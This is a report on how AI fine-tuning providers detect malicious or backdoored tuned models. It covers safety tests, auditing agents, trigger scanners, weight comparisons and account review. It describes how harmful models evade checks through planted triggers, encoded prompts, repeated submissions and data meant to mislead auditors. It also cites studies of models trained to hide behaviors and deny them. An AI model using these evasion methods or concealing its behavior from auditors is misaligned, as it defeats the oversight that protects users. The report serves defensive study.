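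This test therefore omits the same harms as the data check, such as fraud and bad medical advice. OpenAI's list is broader, but a failure rate for a whole category can hide a narrow problem. Suppose 200 test prompts ask for help with illegal acts, and four of them concern explosives. A model that answers those four and refuses the rest has a failure rate of 2%, which may well be under the threshold.

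When a customer pauses a job on Microsoft's service, the unfinished model can be deployed only after a safety evaluation. OpenAI's manual describes a test of "the resulting model" and doesn't mention earlier checkpoints, which may be less safe than the final model.

### What customers learn from a failed test

Both companies tell the customer which categories failed. OpenAI puts a message in the job's record, and the customer's software can also retrieve the result for each category. OpenAI suggests using these results to decide what to change before retraining, and consulting its published rules of model behavior for ideas about additional training data. Microsoft's sample message lists violence and self-harm, and includes a request to review the training data and resubmit the job. Microsoft doesn't charge for a training run whose model fails.

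Knowing which category the model failed helps an honest customer start looking for the cause. If a charity tunes a model on crisis-line conversations and the model fails on self-harm, the charity knows which examples to reread. But it doesn't learn which test prompts the model failed or how far it was over the threshold, so it may have to guess at the cause and spend time on each new attempt.

A dishonest customer learns from the same message which part of the model's behavior caused the rejection. If failed runs are free, the customer can keep trying until a version passes. A bare "no" would reveal less, but the charity wouldn't know what to fix. The provider can keep the helpful message and limit its misuse by changing the test prompts between attempts and counting failures by account. Even Microsoft can count failures, because it keeps the verdicts. An honest customer's failures should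 become rarer as the data improves, so a long series of failures in the same category is a good reason for a person to look at the account.

### Why a harmful model can pass

A standard test measures how a tuned model responds to ordinary harmful questions in plain language. The model may behave quite differently when the input contains a trigger or has an unusual form. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that models with a planted trigger behave normally under almost all conditions.

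Asking more questions hardly helps. If a share q of the test prompts happens to contain the trigger, the chance that a test of n prompts never sets it off is

(1 − q)ⁿ

For a phrase the customer invented, q is practically zero, and the test misses it whether n is 300 or 300,000. Letting the model write freely isn't much better. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted behavior connected to Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one related to Harry Potter, and that one would not have triggered the behavior.

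Fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only on certain prompts, even if the customer didn't intend it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, which is roughly what a software firm might upload by accident. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the models gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% (GPT-4o) and 2.1% (GPT-4.1) of standard questions. When the researchers asked for the answers in a format that resembled code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Another GPT-4o variant, whose training data was partly about seafood, never gave a misaligned answer to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

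These models looked safe because the test questions didn't resemble their training data. But the provider has that data, so it can write test questions with the same style, system messages and subjects. Writing them by hand for every job would take far too long, which is a reason to have a language model do it.

### How an auditing agent works

Egler and colleagues built such an auditor from Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic released in 2025. They gave it no special training, only instructions and up to six tools:

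- It can open the training file and read examples one at a time.
- It can have a cheaper model summarize the whole file in batches of 100 examples and copy out suspicious lines word for word.
- It can put the same question to the base model and the tuned model and compare the answers.
- It can run a standard benchmark, the HEx-PHI set of harmful requests.
- It can run an adapted version of that benchmark, with a system message from the training file, for example, or with every request rewritten to match the training data.
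- It can write and run Python code, mostly to translate between plain text and encoded text.

The auditor decides which tools to use and in what order. It typically starts by reading a few training examples and guessing what the job teaches. It then tests the guess by writing a harmful request in the style of the file and sending it to both the base model and the tuned model. In one audit, the file contained encoded text. The auditor worked out the code from three examples and used it to ask for help with a violent crime. The base model gave a confused reply, but the tuned model answered in detail. A standard test would have missed this because the tuned model misbehaved only when prompted with encoded text.

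The auditor finishes by writing a report that includes its evidence and a risk score from 0 to 10. Its instructions define 0–2 as minimal risk, 5–6 as some harmful answers in specific contexts, and 9–10 as severe and systematic failure. The auditor is also instructed to consider whether harmful answers are specific enough to be useful and whether the problem is limited to one subject.

### Results on thirteen jobs

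Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on eight malicious and five harmless jobs, all run on OpenAI's service with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. They took the malicious jobs from earlier research and included only those that had worked, so the fact that OpenAI's checks stopped none of them doesn't mean the checks catch nothing. The harmless jobs used Alpaca, the similar HelpSteer collection, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

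The auditor examined every job 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of harmless ones per set. The table shows the detection rate at three false positive rates. AUROC is the chance that a random audit of a malicious job scores higher than a random audit of a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the last row, a main auditor read the reports of ten separate audits and investigated further before giving a score.

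| Tools | Detected at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
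| Data, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of the above and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |
| Ten audits combined, data and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.843 |

At a 1% false positive rate, the auditor detected 56.2% of malicious jobs with all its tools, 23.1% with the training data alone and 19.4% with the standard benchmark alone. Questioning the models without seeing the data was nearly useless because the auditor had no basis for choosing its questions. Access to both the data and the model is therefore much more useful than access to either alone, which is a problem for any company that tests a tuned model without access to the customer's file.

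Combining ten audits raised detection from 5.6% to 49.4%, with the same two tools and no false positives. A single auditor sometimes fixates on a few odd examples, but a reader of all ten reports can see that the other nine found nothing.

#### Which jobs were hardest

With all tools and a 1% false positive rate, the auditor caught every malicious job at least some of the time. It did worst on a job whose training data contained no readable sign of its purpose. When it did catch that job, it had often mistaken an innocent instruction in the file for an attempt to defeat refusals, and the questions it then wrote happened to draw out harmful answers. Of two jobs that used codes, the more complicated one was harder for it to detect. Without the summaries, it usually missed a job with only a few bad examples in a large file, because it was unlikely to open the right lines by chance.

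Jobs with a planted trigger received some of the highest scores, but this result probably overstates the auditor's ability to detect such jobs. The trigger was a well-known phrase from earlier research, and Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude's training data included discussion of it. A phrase that appears in no published paper might look less alarming.

#### False alarms, and who the auditor is

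Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. The model tuned on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse, although its answers were not very coherent, and training on Alpaca is known to weaken refusals. The insecure code for teaching counted as harmless because earlier tests had found no broader misalignment after training on it. *Conditional misalignment* has since reported that GPT-4.1 trained on this data is misaligned when a question resembles the training prompts. Other alarms were plain mistakes. The auditor gave high scores to the job about proteins and disease because it wrongly classified the file as teaching false medical information.

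A more capable auditor won't necessarily raise fewer false alarms, because it can get a harmful answer even from a harmless model if it has enough freedom to rewrite its questions. Asking the base model the same question helps identify these false alarms, because an answer that the base and tuned models both give wasn't caused by the customer's fine-tuning.

Detection also depends on which model does the auditing. Using only the training data and questions to the tuned model, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of malicious jobs at a 1% false positive rate, against 20.3% for Claude. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, correctly gave harmless jobs low scores but missed the malicious ones because it couldn't draw out the harmful behavior. Egler and colleagues could not use Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, because its safeguards made it refuse to work with dangerous subjects and encoded text. A provider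 that uses its own best model as an auditor may need a version with those safeguards relaxed, which it then has to guard carefully.

An attacker could also write training data meant to mislead the auditor. The researchers' attempts to distract it failed, but they expect a more skilled attacker might succeed.

#### Cost

An audit with data and questions took about 24 steps and several minutes, and cost about $1. The researchers' average training job cost $120, so the audit added less than 1%. The other tools make an audit longer and more expensive. Ten audits and a main auditor would cost at least $11, or about 9% of the average job. But even a single audit would have cost at least five times as much as Qi and colleagues' small job, which used ten examples. A provider can't skip audits of small jobs to save money, but it can charge a minimum price that covers the audit.

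### How far to trust the 56%

The 1% false positive rate is imprecise because it rests on one false alarm in 100 audits. With all tools, the provider would reach that rate by blocking every job that scores 9 or 10, since one audit of a harmless job scored 9. Blocking only jobs that score 10 would avoid that false alarm but reduce detection from 56.2% to 6.2%.

The measured effect of adding tools also depends on chance. At a 1% false positive rate, the auditor's detection rate was 4.2% without Python and 56.2% with it. At a 5% false positive rate, the two figures were 59.5% and 60.1%, and the AUROC was identical. The large jump at 1% probably comes from the scores of a few harmless audits and has little to do with Python. By AUROC, the auditor did worse with the full set of tools than with the training data alone. A provider that wants almost no false alarms would have done better with the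 adapted benchmark and no summaries, or with combined audits.

One false alarm in 100 harmless audits would be compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to about 5.4% if the audits were independent. They aren't, because they cover only five jobs, and an auditor that misjudges a file once is likely to misjudge it again. A provider's customers will also upload thousands of kinds of file that the study didn't include. To show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 1%, a provider would need to audit about 300 different harmless jobs without a false alarm.

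The 56.2% figure has a similar weakness. It is an average over eight jobs, some of which the auditor nearly always caught and others it rarely did, so the rate on a real service depends on which kinds of attack customers choose. Customers may also try more than once. If each audit has a 56% chance of catching a job, a customer who can submit it twice has about a 68% chance of getting it through at least once. A provider should therefore keep a record of every file it blocks, or at least a fingerprint of it, and treat near copies as suspect.

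However, the auditor was a 2025 model, and much stronger ones are now available. They would probably be better at decoding text and following up a suspicion, though this is a guess until somebody repeats the experiment. In November 2026, *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) still cited 56.2% as the result for an auditor that sees the training data.

### Auditing without the training file

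Later research has mostly tested auditors who have the model but not the fine-tuning data, which makes the task harder. Anthropic is in a similar position on Amazon Bedrock.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to it. An agent built from Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. When the agent could use only ordinary conversation, one of its ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

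Extra tools helped less than the researchers had hoped. The best was a second model that wrote many varied openings for the suspect model to continue and returned all the results. This raised the agent's success rate to 58.0%. Giving the agent summaries from Petri, an automatic auditor, lowered the rate to 30.9%, and one method of adjusting the suspect model's activations to make it more honest lowered it to 22.3%. Some of these tools had produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the agent used them too little, couldn't pick the evidence out of the noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap", and it may also explain why more tools didn't always help Egler and colleagues' auditor.

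Nearly all of the improvement was on models trained on documents describing their hidden behavior. Models trained on example conversations, as in an ordinary supervised fine-tuning job, remained hard to audit. The agent was also told that every model had a hidden behavior, so the study did not measure false alarms.

Microsoft's scanner is designed to recover the trigger itself. Tuned models tend to memorize the examples that planted the behavior, so the scanner gets the model to repeat pieces of its training data, looks for phrases that recur, and ranks them by how strongly they change the model's attention and narrow its choice of words. It needs the weights but no further training, and Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights, including some with adapters. It works best if the trigger always produces the same response. For models that write varied insecure code, it recovered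 a working trigger in most of six cases, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). A provider that has the training file can search it for recurring phrases, so the scanner is mainly useful to one that has deleted the file or never saw it.

### Comparing the tuned model with the base model

A provider always has the base model, and some of the most promising tests compare the tuned model with it directly instead of searching for a prompt that exposes a problem. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the difference between the two models' activations on the first few words of random text reveals the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding this difference to the tuned model's activations makes it write text that resembles the training data, which an auditing agent can then read.

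#### Comparing predictions

Bulut tested a simpler comparison on Gemma 3 270M, a very small open-weight model. Some of the tuned versions contained a trigger that made them write code that contacts the wrong web address. Both models read six ordinary programming tasks with correct answers, and at every position a script compared the probabilities they gave to each possible next token. It recorded the tokens for which

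p_tuned(token) ÷ p_base(token) ≥ 2

and kept those that appeared at the same kind of position in at least three tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the list together with a short statement of what the training was supposed to change.

GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of 47 models with the planted behavior, and only 1 of 160 harmless ones in the largest comparison group, even though none of the six tasks contained the trigger. The training that planted the behavior had apparently made the wrong address slightly more likely even without the trigger. The tuned models still wrote the right address, so a test that looks only at finished answers would have found nothing.

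Bulut mainly studied a different method, in which GPT-6 Astra read a one-page summary of how the weights had changed and the script never ran the tuned model on any text. This method caught 40 of the 47 and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 harmless models. But it caught none of 48 models whose planted behavior was in an adapter. Comparing predictions caught 41 of those 48 and wrongly flagged one of 48 harmless adapters. Hosted services commonly use adapters, so a provider should prefer comparing predictions.

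Bulut used 320 separately trained harmless models to show with 95% confidence that the weight summary's false positive rate was below 4.1%, which is much stronger evidence than five jobs could provide. The evidence is otherwise narrow, because the models are hundreds of times smaller than those providers sell, most tests used one kind of planted behavior, and nobody tried to evade the method. GPT-6 Astra never detected a one-character change in the address from the weight summary.

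The statement of purpose greatly affected the verdicts. When it allowed the change of address, GPT-6 Astra, working from the weight summary, flagged only 1 of the 47 models. Bulut assumes the statement is true because it comes from the firm that ordered the training. On a fine-tuning service, it would come from the customer, who may be the attacker. The statement is still useful, since a customer who wants to hide a change can't declare it without revealing it.

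#### Measuring the direction of the weight change

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, look only at the direction in which a job moves the weights. The provider first trains a few reference models on harmful answers and a few on refusals and ordinary tasks, and averages the weight changes of each group. It then approximates the customer's weight change as a mixture of the harmful average, with coefficient a, and the harmless average, with coefficient b:

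score = a ÷ (a + b)

If the best fit has a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, the score is 0.25. In tests on four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, the score rose almost perfectly in step with the share of harmful examples in the training file. It stayed low when the same harmful requests were paired with refusals, so a customer who trains a model to refuse more firmly shouldn't be flagged. Four to eight reference models of each kind were enough, and the method works with adapters.

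The method's AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00 in four kinds of test, but the harmful training examples were openly harmful, so a good data filter would probably have caught many of them. Triggers are harder to detect. According to Bulut, the method could detect them only when the reference models also had triggers, and its AUROC was then 0.72.

#### Retraining a copy

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the auditor briefly trains a copy of the suspect model on blatant examples of a bad behavior. The auditor lets only a small random share of the weights change, typically 3% to 25% of an adapter. Under this restriction, a model that already has the behavior in hidden form picks it up quickly, while a model that has to learn it from scratch does not.

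The ten prompting methods tried first could not distinguish five models with hidden behavior from five without it, but the brief retraining could. It also distinguished seven of the *AuditBench* models from their base model, using examples that were related to the hidden behavior but didn't match it exactly.

A provider is well placed to use this test because the base model is an ideal control. But the provider has to choose in advance which behaviors to look for and train a separate copy for each, which would quickly become expensive on small jobs. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their test with other methods in a realistic audit.

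### Use by providers

Neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's manual mentions auditing agents or a comparison with the base model. Egler and colleagues consider their auditor unready for production because attackers would still often get past it. That is a good reason not to rely on it alone. But a provider that already runs a standard test loses little by adding a one-dollar audit, provided a high score leads to a closer look rather than an automatic block.

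OpenAI has little reason to add an auditor now, since it is closing its fine-tuning service. Microsoft has more reason to add one. In February 2026, davevoutila wrote that hundreds of customers were using tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service. With that many customers, Microsoft could afford to audit every job. To protect customers' data, it could keep only the auditor's score, but it would then have no report to consult when a customer disputes the result.

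## Telling legitimate customization from malicious fine-tuning

When an auditor gives a job a high score or a filter rejects a file, the provider still has to decide whether to release the model and whether to keep the customer. Asking only whether the job is malicious mixes up three questions: what the customer intended, what the training data contains, and what the tuned model does.

### Intent, content and effect

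The three questions have different answers in each of these jobs.

| Job | Customer's intent | Training data | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forum trains a moderation classifier | Honest | Full of hate speech | Labels hate speech but doesn't write it |
| A security firm trains a model to test networks | Honest | Working exploit code | Helps with attacks, as the firm wanted |
| A publisher trains a model on Kashmiri text | Honest | Harmless | Sometimes fails to refuse |
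| A game studio trains a character who swears | Honest | Crude but harmless | Crude, and occasionally hostile |
| A shop trains a model on everyday questions | Honest | Harmless | Complies with many harmful requests |
| An attacker trains a model on innocent-looking examples | Malicious | Looks harmless | Complies with many harmful requests |

A reviewer may be unable to tell the shop from the attacker, since their files and their tuned models look much the same.

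Fine-tuning a moderation classifier uses the most offensive data but produces the least harmful model. Amazon promotes this kind of tuning for its Nova models. In *Customizing text content moderation with Amazon Nova*, Shin reports that it raised F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by an average of 7.3% on three benchmarks. A reviewer can test such a model with hateful posts and harmful requests, and should get a label each time. It helps to read some of the replies, because an automatic judge may mark a bare label such as "violence" as unsafe, much as one marked single-letter answers unsafe in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests.

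The security firm is a harder case because it wants the model to stop refusing certain requests. Terra Security, for example, tuned Nova Pro to build penetration-testing agents, according to *Build AI your way with Amazon Nova customization*, a summary of a 2025 conference talk. A safety test that counts every answer about hacking as a failure would block the product such a firm is paying for. The reviewer should check whether the model has also stopped refusing harmful requests unrelated to security. If it writes exploits but still refuses to help with poisons and fraud, the training did what the firm asked. If it now helps with all three, the provider shouldn't release it, even if the firm is honest.

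The effect of training on insecure code also depends on the conversation around it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions after training on insecure code that users hadn't asked for. The same code had no similar effect when users requested it for teaching, and the researchers suggest this is because the model learns from the apparent motive behind an answer as well as its content. A filter that checks only the answers would give both training files the same score.

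Betley and colleagues also found that models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and that models trained to comply with such requests didn't become broadly misaligned. A reviewer who finds that a model is broadly misaligned shouldn't assume that it also complies with harmful requests, or the reverse.

The blog post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a small experiment that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 factual answers that another model had rewritten in vulgar language. An automatic judge rated many of the tuned model's answers as misaligned, and it kept giving lower scores for bad language even after the author told it to ignore tone. When the author read the 75 worst-rated answers, only 10 were clearly malicious and 2 were merely selfish. Most of the low scores were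 therefore false alarms, but training on the same kind of answers without swearing had produced no malicious answers at all. A studio that fine-tunes a model to play a swearing character may therefore get a slightly more malicious model than it intended.

Customers can also get a harmful model from data they tried to clean. In *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*, a customer on OpenAI's forum reports running every training prompt through the company's moderation tool. The tuned model still sometimes produced discriminatory or violent text, and the customer worried about losing their account.

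Harmful-looking training examples are weak evidence that a customer means harm or that the fine-tuned model will cause it. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, a public collection that Egler and colleagues used for one of their harmless fine-tuning jobs, including a musing about death. In a malicious job that also contained HelpSteer examples, the tool flagged none of the examples that caused the harm.

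### Judging by effect

The main reason to judge a fine-tuning job by its effect on the model, rather than by the customer's intent, is that a model that helps someone build a bomb does the same harm even if the customer meant well. The provider can also measure the effect, repeat the test and show the result to a second reviewer, without guessing the customer's intent. The same test applies to an unknown startup and a large bank.

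Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI make a similar case about ordinary requests in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They gave o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse requests that seemed malicious, two differently worded requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. The model answered one in full and refused the other.

For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model on the safety of its answers instead. The reward for an answer was

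reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is, while a safe answer that offers only partial help still earns something. In tests on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, this training made answers safer when the request could serve either a good or a bad purpose. Safety on openly malicious requests stayed about the same.

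Fine-tuning reviewers can have trouble judging a customer's statement of purpose because an honest and a dishonest customer could write the same one. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on matched versions of a task with harmless, ambiguous and malicious purposes, and found that minor rewording could reverse a model's behavior. A provider that uses a language model to read customers' statements should reword some of them and check whether the model's verdict changes.

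The drawback is that honest customers lose models because of accidents they could not have foreseen, some of which the provider may have caused. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports training a model on the same dataset and settings as an earlier one that had passed OpenAI's safety tests, but the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this.

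A provider that judges a fine-tuning job only by its effect on the model also misses failed attempts. Suppose a customer uploads 500 malware requests paired with full answers, but the provider's safety penalty keeps the model's refusals intact. The model passes its tests, so the provider would release it and keep a customer who is likely to try again.

### Judging by intent

Intent matters because it helps predict what a customer will do next. A model that writes exploits is useful to a security firm and dangerous in the hands of a criminal gang, even if both versions get the same test results. A customer who has tried to remove refusals once may come back with a method the provider can't detect. Intent also matters for fairness, because closing the account of a publisher whose Kashmiri model lost some refusals would punish someone who did nothing wrong. It would also hardly deter attackers.

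Attackers can fake evidence of legitimacy by registering a company, putting up a website and writing a sensible description of a product. Honest customers may also describe their purpose vaguely or in poor English. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that intent can be subjective even in a single request, such as one to exploit a flaw in a program. Their classifier labeled some arguably ambiguous requests malicious.

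However, staged evidence nearly always points toward innocence, because attackers have good reason to invent a respectable purpose and hardly anyone invents a criminal one. A provider should therefore give more weight to a clear sign of bad intent than to a reassuring explanation. OpenAI's policy for GPT-5 treats requests similarly. The main test is whether an answer would make harm materially easier, but if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy otherwise allows.

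Even when a fine-tuning job shows signs of bad intent, the customer may not be responsible. Someone may have stolen the customer's login, or one employee may have acted alone, so the provider should find out who submitted the job before blaming the customer.

### Using effect for the model and intent for the account

A provider can use both standards, considering the effect of the fine-tuning when it decides whether to release the model and the customer's intent when it decides what to do about the account.

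| | Tuned model passes its tests | Tuned model fails |
|---|---|---|
| No good evidence of bad intent | Release the model | Block the model, help the customer repair it, and take no action against the account |
| Strong evidence of bad intent | Hold the model back, test it further, and suspend the account | Block the model and close the account |

Blocking a model delays an honest customer, but the provider can reverse the decision and refund the fee. Moderate evidence is therefore enough to justify a block. Closing an account can shut down every product the customer has built on the provider's models, so it should require much stronger evidence.

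When there is strong evidence of bad intent, the provider should give a passing result less weight, because standard tests miss behavior that depends on a trigger. It should withhold the model until it has investigated more thoroughly.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a service runs 10,000 jobs and 10 of them are malicious. Its auditor detects 56.2% of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. That is the highest detection rate Egler and colleagues got at that false positive rate in tests on thirteen jobs. The table also shows the results for 100 malicious jobs.

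| | 10 malicious jobs | 100 malicious jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious jobs flagged | 5.6 | 56.2 |
| Harmless jobs flagged | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Malicious jobs missed | 4.4 | 43.8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 5.3%, or about 1 in 19 | 36%, or just over 1 in 3 |

The ratio of right to wrong flags is

right flags ÷ wrong flags = (malicious jobs ÷ harmless jobs) × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate)

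With 10 malicious jobs and 9,990 benign ones, the odds that a flagged job is malicious are (10 ÷ 9,990) × 56.2, or about 0.056. A flag from the auditor multiplies the odds by about 56, but they started at only about one in a thousand.

If every flag led to an automatic ban and each customer submitted one job, the provider would ban about 100 honest customers to remove six malicious ones. Even with ten times as many attackers, most of the banned customers would be honest. Nine in ten flags would be correct only if nearly 1,400 of the 10,000 jobs were malicious, or if, with 10 malicious jobs, the false positive rate fell to about one in 16,000. To show with 95% confidence that an auditor is that accurate, a provider would have to test it on about 48,000 harmless jobs without a false alarm. Automatic bans based on one score are therefore not viable for now.

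Rules that count flags are also unfair to busy customers. Someone who runs 50 harmless jobs a year has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. Errors often aren't independent, because a customer whose data always contains the same odd feature may get a flag on every job.

Human review is much more practical. In the first example there are about 106 flags, so at two hours each, one person could review them all in less than six weeks. Suppose the reviewer confirms 80% of the malicious jobs that the auditor flagged and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves about ten jobs, of which roughly half are malicious. This is a much higher share than among the original flags, but if the provider banned these customers without further evidence, about half the bans would be mistakes.

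The calculation also assumes that the reviewer doesn't repeat the auditor's mistakes. A reviewer who starts with the auditor's report on the protein data, for example, may also mistake the data for false medical information, so it would be better to read some of the file first.

Some of the 100 false alarms may still be good reasons to block a model. The auditor's score depends on how the tuned model behaves, whatever the customer's purpose, but Egler and colleagues counted a high score as correct only if the job came from a known attack. They would therefore have counted an accurate warning about an honest customer's model as a false positive, which means a flag is more likely to be right that a model is harmful than that the customer is malicious.

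### What rejected customers report

Public complaints give some idea of what false alarms look like, but they can't be used to estimate how often a provider is wrong. Outsiders can't inspect the files, some of the rejections may have been correct, and customers whose jobs ran smoothly rarely write about it.

In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic describes trying to tune GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse. The training file contained some crude language, and OpenAI rejected it, although the same task had worked with GPT-3.5. Support suggested removing the problematic examples, but then the results could not have been compared with earlier ones. The academic then tried a public research dataset of political opinions from Twitter and got the same error. Another customer in the thread reported that OpenAI had rejected election campaign emails.

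Other complaints concern inconsistent results. A customer in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* ran two jobs at once with the same training and validation data, except that one labeled the standing instruction "system" and the other "developer". One finished and OpenAI blocked the other. In *This fine-tuned model was blocked*, a supervised job on 1,000 answers succeeded, but preference tuning with the same answers as the preferred ones failed at the end. That failure may have been correct, since preference tuning also uses the non-preferred answers and can change the model differently.

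The inconsistent cases suggest that the provider should rerun the check that raised the flag before a reviewer draws any conclusion about a customer.

### Signals, from strongest to weakest

The strongest evidence comes from tests tailored to the training file. If the tuned model gives harmful help when a question resembles the training data, and the base model refuses the same question, the reviewer knows that training caused a dangerous change. The evidence is stronger if the harmful behavior depends on an unusual phrase that appears throughout the file. Even then, the customer may be innocent, because honest data can cause misbehavior that appears only in certain contexts, as *Conditional misalignment* found with mixtures of ordinary answers and insecure code.

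Tests of a model's internal state may help separate harmful changes from merely unusual ones. *CANARY* (2026) compared training on harmful medical advice with training on a harmless legal persona and on random tokens. The method's internal signal didn't respond to the persona or the random tokens. In a separate test that amplified the effects of training, the model gave harmful answers to up to 4 of 30 prompts when 7.5% of its training data was bad medical advice, and to up to 8 of 30 when the share was 15%. It gave no harmful answers after the other two kinds of training. This suggests that the method could avoid flagging customers who only want a new style. A more demanding comparison would use sound medical advice, which is what an honest clinic would upload.

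A mismatch between the stated purpose and the data is weaker evidence. A warranty firm that uploads chemistry lessons may have changed its plans or chosen the wrong file, or a contractor may have mixed in public data to preserve the model's general knowledge. The reviewer should ask the customer about the mismatch, because a specific answer is easier to check than the original one-line description. For instance, if the firm says it also sells laboratory equipment, it should have a catalog.

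Repeated submissions that narrowly fail could come from an attacker looking for a filter's limits, but they could equally come from a customer following instructions, since Microsoft's error message asks customers to fix the data and try again. One customer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* reports cutting a dataset from 120 lines to 15 to get it accepted. Others describe doing something that would look very much like probing in a log. They say they split their files and submitted the pieces separately to find out which lines caused the problem.

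The reviewer can compare the customer's successive attempts. When an honest customer removes bad examples, both the filter's score and the harmful behavior should decline. If the data looks cleaner each time but the trained models remain just as harmful, the customer may be hiding the problem instead of fixing it. This isn't proof, because harmless data can also weaken refusals.

Account history is the weakest of these signals, because honest newcomers have no record and attackers can buy or steal accounts with good ones. Old flags may also be wrong. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer who reports spending about $35,000 with OpenAI in a year says they were wrongly flagged several times. The latest flag was for "harassment" in a job that, according to the customer, only taught the model a specialized programming language.

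A record of reviewed projects is more informative than a record of payments. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone replying on OpenAI's behalf describes a "trust tier" based on reviews of customers' use cases, and says nobody can get past the checks just by paying more. But a trusted customer's next job may differ from the one the provider reviewed.

### Graded responses to a flagged job

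The mildest response is to explain the problem. OpenAI and Microsoft name the categories that failed, but customers complain that they can't find the examples responsible. One pointed out that a single political comment in a 1,000-line file could be the cause. The Microsoft error messages that Ayala and Cohen posted have a blank space for line numbers, though they may have deleted the numbers themselves. A complete list of flagged lines would help an attacker work out what the filter catches. Showing a few is a reasonable compromise, especially if the text is openly violent and the customer can recognize it anyway.

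Next, the provider can offer to repair the model. For the shop, it could use Zhang and colleagues' scores to remove the examples that move the model most toward compliance, or it could add refusals to the training data. The Kashmiri publisher would probably need some refusals in Kashmiri. The customer should see what the provider changed and test whether the model still does its job.

A provider can restore a fine-tuned model's refusals without accusing the customer of anything, because the repair removes what an attacker wants without taking away what an honest customer needs. But it won't fix a medical assistant that favors one company's drug, since that model may never have lost any refusals.

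If a customer needs some of the flagged behavior, the provider can release the model with restrictions. The security firm might get a model that only its verified staff can use, with relaxed limits on exploit code and normal limits on everything else. *Build AI your way with Amazon Nova customization* describes adapters of this general kind that AWS has prepared for its Nova models. They relax some restrictions for cybersecurity, law enforcement and media while keeping core protections. A firm that starts from such an adapter has less reason to train refusals away itself, so a fine-tuning job that still removes them broadly deserves more suspicion.

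A person should review the job if the evidence is unclear, if the customer disputes the result, or if the provider is considering action against the account. The reviewer needs to know the subject, because someone unfamiliar with protein research may make the same mistake as the auditor. With the customer's permission, the reviewer can read the disputed examples and ask the customer about them. The provider should set a deadline for the review. A customer in the thread about political data reported that two of OpenAI's teams had not replied after a month, a delay that could ruin a small project.

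The last step is to refuse. The provider can refuse one job and still accept others from the customer, which is appropriate if the model is too dangerous to release but nothing suggests bad intent. Some refusals should not depend on the customer's explanation. AWS tells public-sector customers that some restrictions on sensitive uses are absolute and that a provider can waive others through an exception process.

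A provider should have at least two independent pieces of evidence before closing an account, such as harmful behavior in a tailored test and a false stated purpose. If the danger is immediate, the provider can suspend the account while a person investigates. It should give the customer a reason and let them appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the first decision.

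## Monitoring tuned models in use and responding to abuse

Checks before release miss some malicious jobs, and a customer may start misusing a tuned model months after the provider approves it. The provider therefore has to monitor tuned models in use and decide in advance how it will respond to abuse.

### What the provider can still see and do

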